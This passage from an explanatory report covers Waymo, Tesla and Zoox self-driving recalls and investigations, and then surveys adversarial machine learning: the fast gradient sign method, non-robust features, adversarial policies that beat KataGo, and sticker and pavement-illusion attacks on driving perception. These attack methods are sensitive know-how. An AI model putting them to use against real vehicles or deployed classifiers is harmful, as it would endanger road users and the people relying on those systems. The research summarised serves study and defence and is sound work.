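The evidence on construction zones is more mixed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. As Waymo described them, these were failures of perception.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure. Waymo did not say how many cars had each problem.

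Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also expanded the help that remote staff could give.

Distribution shift is a plausible cause here because freeways were fairly new to the service. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A system with most of its experience on city streets might well handle freeway closures badly. But Waymo had carried employees in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in 2024, and had tested on freeways with safety drivers before that. Its training data probably included some freeway construction, though the recall report doesn't indicate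 how much.

### Smoke, glare and fog

Bad visibility can make perception fail, which leaves the planner without the information it needs. In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported a recall by Amazon's robotaxi company in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*. "Confused" could mean that thick smoke hides objects from the car's cameras and lidar, or that the car detects the smoke but responds to it badly, as Waymo's car did with the flood water.

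The evidence of failed perception is stronger for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the reasons for that decision.

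In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, conditions such as glare and airborne dust seem to have reduced what the cameras could see, and the software meant to detect this apparently either missed it or alerted the driver too late. Any warning from FSD came immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

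NHTSA alleges that the system is defective because it fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. With a timely warning, a driver could have taken over even if the cameras detected nothing.

These crashes are also weak evidence of distribution shift. NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so they were probably in the training data. If glare overexposes the part of an image that contains the car ahead, more training cannot recover what the camera did not record, though it might still help the system detect that its view is poor.

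Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it would probably not have changed the other six.

The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify such crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

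In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the missing information, including monthly mileage with FSD switched on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. The agency asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla has claimed since April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, removes the problem of glare. NHTSA asks for test results and a list of the cars that have it. The letter contains no findings, and NHTSA still calls the defect alleged.

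### What happened after the fixes

Waymo has corrected many of its failures one type of scene at a time. In an earlier case, it recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could make them hit chains and gates, according to NHTSA. Several later corrections did not end the problem.

| Situation | What Waymo did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Installed new software by 17 November 2025 | At least four more violations by January |
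| Freeway ramp closures | Restricted freeway driving in April 2026 until it had improved the response to closures | Seven cars entered lanes with active construction on 18 May |
| Flooded roads | Kept cars away from risky places and weather from 20 April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
| Freeway construction zones | Installed new software by 29 June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |

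By 1 December 2025, two weeks after Waymo finished the school-bus update, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted its 20th citation (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused. By January, the city's total was at least two dozen (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

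At least one later violation had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January, in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its system then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Waymo's fix, which stopped the car from yielding to the wrong priority, could not have prevented this because a person had given the system false information.

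In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether the school-bus remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations occurred after the remedy. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the cars drove with the original fault for only about eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and about a year has passed since. Even if the rate had dropped to a sixth, there would have been about as many violations after the update as before it. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026.

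The later freeway incidents are harder to explain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo's filing for recall 26E086 lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The DMV told CBS News that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed.

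One of the incidents behind the ban involved a traffic break rather than a construction zone. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass the California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running one. Hogan argues that driving software has trouble with novel situations, and admits that his first traffic break confused him too, although he slowed down and stayed behind the police. But traffic breaks happen regularly in California, so they may not have been new to Waymo's system.

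The recall terms "construction zone" and "closed lane" each cover many different scenes. A closure may consist of a sign at a ramp, a row of cones or a weaving patrol car, and a system that has learnt to respond to one may not respond to the others. On 20 November, the day after Waymo filed the two recalls, one of its cars had trouble with police tape on an ordinary Phoenix street, where the freeway ban did not apply. According to Waymo's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the tape came loose from a patrol car and fell in front of the stopped Waymo, which then inched forward until an officer signalled it to stop.

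Experiments differ on how far a correction carries over to other conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra training hardly helped a robot policy handle a different set of changes, but in tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, it did help a driving model handle new objects. Waymo's updates may resemble either case. To find out, we would need to know how many closed lanes its cars approached, and how many they entered, before and after each update.

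It is also hard to confirm quickly that a fix has worked. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations for the original school-bus fault came over about seven weeks, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. If such events happen independently and their rate has not changed, the probability of seeing none in 3.6 million miles is e⁻³, or about 5%. Waymo would therefore need 3.6 million miles without a citation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and 36 million to be equally confident that it had fallen by at least 90%. At two million miles a week, the whole fleet would take 18 weeks to drive 36 million miles.

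Waymo began installing the update about six weeks after the first known event, so it can't have waited for that kind of evidence. Companies can test an update much faster in simulation or on recorded drives, but such tests cover only the scenes that engineers have recorded or thought of. That is a reason to restrict the service while the evidence accumulates. Waymo did this on freeways but declined to do it around Austin's school buses.

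In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Philip Koopman treats the repeated failures as a reason to doubt Waymo's process for checking its fixes. He asks what has changed that should make anyone believe the next quick fix will work, and whether the failures are a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, where changing one behaviour without affecting others can be difficult. His suspicion is reasonable, but the recall reports neither confirm nor rule it out. The one failure that Waymo explained in detail came from a conflict between a prediction method and a separate feature, which can also happen in a traditional pipeline.

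### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash record still looks much better than that of human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that, by Waymo's figures, the company's cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

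Each of these percentages compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile) / (human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo, which has an interest in the result, computed both the percentages and the comparison. The human rate is an estimate that could be misleading if it covered different roads or hours, or if the people compiling it counted crashes differently. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable. NPR also mentions two outside analyses, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

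The difference is large enough to survive a fairly bad benchmark. If the true human crash rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, a reduction of 92% would shrink to 84%. The estimate would have to be more than 12 times too high for the advantage to disappear. There is some independent evidence on the trend, too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. (The number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.)

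A car can have a low average crash rate and still do badly in rare scenes. Xu and colleagues classed about one mile in 3,000 of Waymo's driving as long-tail. Suppose that human drivers crash at the same rate on long-tail miles as on all others, and that a car crashes ten times as often as a human on the long-tail miles but 92% less often on the rest. The car would still have 91.7% fewer crashes overall. If it crashed a hundred times as often as a human on the long-tail miles, the overall reduction would still be about 89%. Human drivers probably crash more often in strange scenes too, which would give those scenes more weight in the average, but the average could still hide a very poor result in them.

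The closed-lane incidents are rare relative to the number of trips. Waymo told CBS News in November that it was providing over half a million trips a week. At that volume, eleven incidents in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 trips, although the rate among trips that used a freeway must have been higher.

The crash rate also leaves out many of the failures, such as a car passing a school bus or driving between construction cones without hitting anything, even if it came close to a child or a worker. But the rate can include a crash in which the system may have done little wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The child got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed between two vehicles. The Waymo was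 travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. The investigation may still conclude that the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school.

Violations can also be compared with those of human drivers, but only if someone counts encounters with stopped buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus as the Waymo did, and the company told CBS News that human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about half a school year, which would come to roughly 50 in a full one. They did better than human drivers at the older rate only if they accounted for more than about one in 200 encounters with stopped buses.

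A crash rate also depends on the mix of roads where the company measured it. Figures from late 2025 almost entirely cover driving before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so they are weak evidence about freeway construction zones. Because Waymo's cars run much the same software, one unfamiliar scene can cause many of them to make the same mistake. One human driver might misread a line of cones that the next reads correctly, but seven Waymo cars drove through the cones on 18 May.

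## Why does the same weakness let an attacker in?

Attackers have reason to look for a mistake that every copy of a model shares, because they can use it against all of the copies. Seven Waymo cars came upon the same line of cones by chance, but an attacker could have put the cones there to get the same result.

A test score or a crash rate measures how often a model makes mistakes in the cases that come up in ordinary use. If a self-driving car mishandles a scene that occurs once in a million miles, neither figure changes much. But an attacker who can stage that scene can make it occur every day, just as an attacker could choose to confront a detector only at night.

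Some researchers therefore treat attacks and distribution shift as one problem. Training constrains a model's answers tightly on cases that are common in the training data, and only loosely on others. Some of its answers on those other cases are wrong, and an attacker looks for them. On this view, a model that handled unfamiliar conditions better would also be harder to attack. That doesn't follow from the argument alone, and the evidence for it is mixed.

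### From average error to worst error

The risk R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] averages a model's loss over the cases as they come. An attacker picks the most harmful change to each input, so a measure of security has to average the worst losses instead:

R_adv(f) = E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For images, this set often contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. If the loss counts errors, 1 − R_adv(f) is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under the worst allowed change.

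R_adv can't be lower than R, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. How much higher it is depends on how the mistakes are spread across inputs. Suppose every image has 1,000 variants that look the same to a person, and a model misclassifies one variant of each image. Its average error over all the variants is 0.1%, but an attacker who can choose the variant succeeds every time. Another model misclassifies every variant of one image in 1,000. Its average error is also 0.1%, but its error under attack is no higher, because it classifies every variant of the other 999 images correctly.

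The attacker also has to find the bad variant. Trying 1,000 variants is easy, but each small colour picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and just raising or lowering each number by a fixed amount gives 2^3072 variants. If the bad ones are rare, random trials will not find one, so the attacker needs a way to calculate where they are.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents a way to do this in a single step. Its explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the inputs x change by η, the score changes by w · η, where w is the list of weights.

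Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. If each input can change by at most 0.05, it can move the score by at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. When the changes have random signs, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then raises the score, for a total of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

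The attacker's change is no larger than the random one on any input, but it has about 32 times the effect. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the ratio is about 388. So random noise is a very poor guide to what an attacker can do with changes of the same size.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that many are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how the network's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

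η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ represents the network's weights, and ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes, one for each pixel. Training software already computes slopes like these, so the attack takes little computation.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, using an ε of 0.25. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. A linear model that distinguished threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A network of this kind trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, which fits the calculation above. For a photograph, an ε of 0.007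 was enough to change a network's answer, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Aligned changes move the score much more than random ones, but they may still not change the model's answer. Suppose the two classes differ by 0.2 on every input, in the direction of the weights. Their typical scores are then 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4 apart, so each is 2 away from the boundary between them, and a change of 1.0 won't alter the answer for a typical image. A linear model is vulnerable when it relies on differences that are small on each input and matter only because there are so many of them.

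*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also gives evidence against the assumption that networks behave linearly near an image. It examined networks made up of linear pieces and found that an image and its altered version lay on different pieces. The network changed pieces significantly more often along the attack's direction than along a random one, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out strict linearity between the two images. But a score can still climb fairly steadily across many pieces, and a one-step attack would be unlikely to succeed so often if it didn't. The objection therefore weakens the claim that linearity is the cause more than it weakens the idea that small changes add up.

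### Useful patterns that people can't see

One reason a model might come to rely on many tiny differences is that they work well together. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs have 1,000 pixels, and every pixel is 0.02 brighter than average in cats and 0.02 darker in dogs. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single pixel is almost useless on its own and nobody would notice the pattern. But a model that adds up the brightness of all the pixels will be right 99.9% of the time.

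An attacker who darkens every pixel of a cat image by 0.04 and brightens every pixel of a dog image by the same amount reverses the pattern exactly. The model is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Random changes of 0.04 in either direction would have left its accuracy at 99.9%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such a pattern a useful but non-robust feature. The two possible answers are y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature is a function f that gives a number for each image x. A feature is useful if it agrees with the answer on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the worst allowed change δ to each image, so that E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] is also above zero. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

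These features resemble the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described, but they may be harder to detect in testing. A shortcut stops predicting the answer when conditions change naturally, as when a pneumonia model is used at a new hospital. A non-robust feature may keep predicting the answer in every natural condition and fail only when someone tampers with the image, so even a varied test set of natural images may not expose it.

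To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter the training images. They picked a target class for each image, changed the image very slightly until the classifier chose that class, and relabeled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat". Then they trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

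| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new classifiers had learnt a good deal from labels that look wrong. The fixed rule is the stricter test because, if it labels every dog "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary dogs cats. The score of 43.7% suggests that the classifier learnt mainly from the faint alterations, and that these contained patterns also found in real cats.

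Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant model remained informative. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. Training on a control set, rebuilt from the features of an ordinary model, gave good accuracy but almost no resistance to attack. Changing the data alone therefore made a large difference here, a result that parallels the dispute over whether the data or the learning method causes failures under natural shift.

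Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar faint patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern harms both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images, and the types that learnt most from them were also the ones the original attack fooled most often. Because attacks can transfer in this way, an attacker without access to a company's model can train a substitute, attack that, and try the result on the real one.

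### The published replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies to the paper published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) checked whether the slight alterations could have introduced robust features. He trained a linear model that could use only such features. After training on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above guessing, so robust features explain part of that result. After training on the images with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result was better supported.

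Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63.1% of the test images, and had it label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it labeled incorrectly and trained a new network on those images with their wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argues that a model's mistakes contain information about the model, so another network can partly reconstruct it from them. If the first network had associated green backgrounds with frogs, it would call a horse on grass a frog, and the second network would learn the same association. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accept this account but see no conflict with their own, since an association that helps on new images is a useful feature.

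*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the reply that most limited the claim. Nakkiran altered images so that one network got them wrong while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting points, still got them right. This kept the attacks from relying on whatever the networks have in common. His attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A classifier trained on his altered images learnt nothing useful from them and got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images from ordinary attacks. This also counts against the simplest form of Wallace's explanation, because Nakkiran's images record the target network's mistakes just as well as images from ordinary attacks do.

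Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no weak spot. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise, and a simple rule would classify the images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network on 10,000 of them until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

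Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs will not be enough while useful non-robust features remain. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. Recent theory still recognizes both kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs", and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. An attacker can do little with bugs like Nakkiran's without the target network or a copy of it, whereas an attack on shared features has a fair chance of working on a model that the attacker has never seen.

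### Errors under random noise

Adversarial examples surprised researchers because they lie so close to images that a model classifies correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that this distance is about what we should expect from the mistakes models make on images with random noise.

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly, and the boundary beyond which it goes wrong is flat and lies at a distance d. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single random number, also with standard deviation σ. The chance of an error is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

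d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. The noisy copies are much further away, because the noise changes every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. The model is therefore right after 99% of random changes of that size, but fails when an attacker chooses a change less than a twentieth as large.

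Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. For most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest error their attack found was at roughly the predicted distance. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest point classified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, there was an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives the right scale, but an attacker may find a much closer error on a particular image than it predicts.

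Ford and colleagues proved a limit for noisy images that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. With σ = 0.1, keeping the median noisy copy more than 0.5 away from any error would require an error rate below Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. No image classifier comes close to that in noise this strong. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with a σ of up to 0.15, and it was right on only 77.5% of new images with that noise.

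The proof covers noisy images, and the claim about clean images rests on measurements. There is at least one exception. Ford and colleagues found that a well-known attack-resistant network for MNIST withstood small changes chosen by an attacker better than an ordinary network, but did no better against random noise.

### Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

An attacker who can't alter an input may still be able to steer a system into a situation that it handles badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far better than any person and had learnt by playing against an opponent, in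 this case itself.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could play only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. When it searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary left a few stones scattered in an area that KataGo controlled, KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for the area because the adversary's stones were still there.

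This is close to a technicality, and it was easy to block. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The defended program was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search. They then trained a new adversary against the defended version. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it without KataGo detecting the danger.

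| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Early pass | 99.9% |
| With the passing rule | None | Ring | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 visits | Ring | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million visits | Ring | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. Both adversaries lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo because they have learnt to reach positions that it plays badly, which were presumably rare in its games against itself. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had not trained against, and human experts learnt to carry it out without a computer's help.

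KataGo's developers later trained it on games against the attack, but the weakness persisted. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the ring, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further versions of the ring.

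Missing coverage is probably not the whole problem, since training on rings should then have gone a long way towards solving it. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the programs learnt to handle the particular rings they had met, but not to judge rings in general. Waymo's successive fixes for closed lanes raised the same difficulty, except that in Go an opponent was looking for the next variant.

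### Does robustness to natural change protect against attack?

Attacks and natural shifts don't exploit exactly the same weakness, so making a model tougher against one doesn't always make it tougher against the other. It largely does for random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that resistance to small changes chosen by an attacker provably brings resistance to random noise. But it also warns that the distances used to define attacks don't correspond to most natural changes.

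For example, Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. It did much better than an ordinary network on noisy images, but on images with the most severe change in contrast, it was right only 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found the same division across a wider range of tests. Error under attack closely tracked error on artificially corrupted images. It also correlated with error under natural shifts, but a model's ordinary accuracy fully explained that correlation. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do better at both, and once that accuracy was known, error under attack added almost nothing to a prediction of error under natural shifts.

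Resistance to attack can even make a model depend more on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model. Suppose one core feature gives the right answer, and three features of the background track it closely in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of ¼ on each of the four. Let the attacker have a budget ε for the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most that this attacker can move the score is ε times the same measure of the weights:

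| | Core feature only | All four features |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the score | ε × √(1²) = ε | ε × √(4 × ¼²) = ε/2 |

Adversarial training favours spreading the weight because this halves the damage. But three-quarters of the score then comes from the background, so the model will go wrong when the background changes. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, the damage is ε whether or not the weight is spread. Adversarial training then has no reason to favour spreading it, unless the background features vary on a larger scale than the core one.

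Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained image networks with ordinary ones, and the results broadly followed this pattern. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images. When the backgrounds came from any class instead of the object's own, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 9.7% in relative terms. The fall was 18.9% for the version trained against the strongest attack that limited the total change to an image. Nine of the ten networks trained against attacks of that type relied on backgrounds more than the ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. On blurred and noisy images, which keep their usual backgrounds, adversarial training reduced accuracy no more than the networks' lower accuracy on unaltered images would predict.

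Even resistance to attack may not survive a change of conditions. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 attack-resistant models under 23 natural shifts and six kinds of attack that their developers had not planned for. The models' accuracy under attack was much lower on shifted images than on familiar ones. The relation between robustness before and after a shift was almost perfectly linear, much like the one Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. A developer can therefore rank defences by testing them under familiar conditions, but will overestimate how much protection they give under different ones.

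Miller and colleagues' lines don't apply to attacks, because the theory behind them assumes the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model. Take a classifier that is 95% accurate in 1,000 dimensions, and move the centre of each class by twice the class's spread. If the direction is random, accuracy typically changes by less than a point. If an attacker picks the direction that opposes the classifier's weights, accuracy falls to 36%. For the same reason, models with similar ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack, depending on how their developers trained them.

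An attacker can exploit any condition in which a model fails, provided they can find it and bring it about. Good average performance does not prevent this, as KataGo's games show. The link between robustness to natural change and robustness to attack is only an association, which is strong for noise, weak for new places and cameras, and sometimes reversed when backgrounds change. The definition of R_adv explains why, since a low value indicates robustness only to the changes in Δ(x). A set that included every change in weather, background and viewpoint would cover natural shifts as well, but nobody knows how to write that set down. Researchers mostly use sets of small pixel changes, which leave out natural changes such as snow.

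## Can attackers fool driving systems on real roads?

Researchers have fooled cameras, lidar and radar in experiments, and they have stopped or misdirected whole driving systems in simulation and on small test cars. Evidence from commercial cars is scarcer and more mixed.

On a road, an attacker usually can't edit the camera image pixel by pixel. They have to change something that the sensors measure, and the change has to keep working as the car gets closer and the angle and light vary. Even if the attack fools the detector, the rest of the driving system may correct the mistake. An attack's success rate against a single component, such as the detector, can therefore differ greatly from how often it makes the car brake, swerve or crash.

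### Signs and road surfaces

Like small pixel changes, a sticker or painted pattern can make a classifier misread a road sign because many slight effects on the model's score add up. The pattern can be visible, since people are used to graffiti and stickers on signs.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveyed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 of attacks on self-driving perception. Attacks that needed no inside knowledge of the model mostly targeted cameras, while most lidar and radar attacks assumed the attacker knew the model in full. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests, and even fewer covered varied weather and light.

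In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked reliably against particular systems but did not carry over well to others, so the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

The road surface is another target. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used pavement art that looks like a solid object from one viewpoint and a distorted marking from elsewhere. They designed the illusions with one object detector and tested them on four others in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Three of the four misread the illusion in every tested frame once the car was within 7 metres, and the fourth did so only at 6 metres. Rain made the attack less effective.

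At 30 mph, a car covers 8 metres in 0.6 seconds and needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it would run over the illusion before stopping. The danger is hard braking with another car close behind. But the success rates in *PHANTOM* count the frames in which a detector was confidently wrong, so they measure the detector alone and don't show how often a car would brake.

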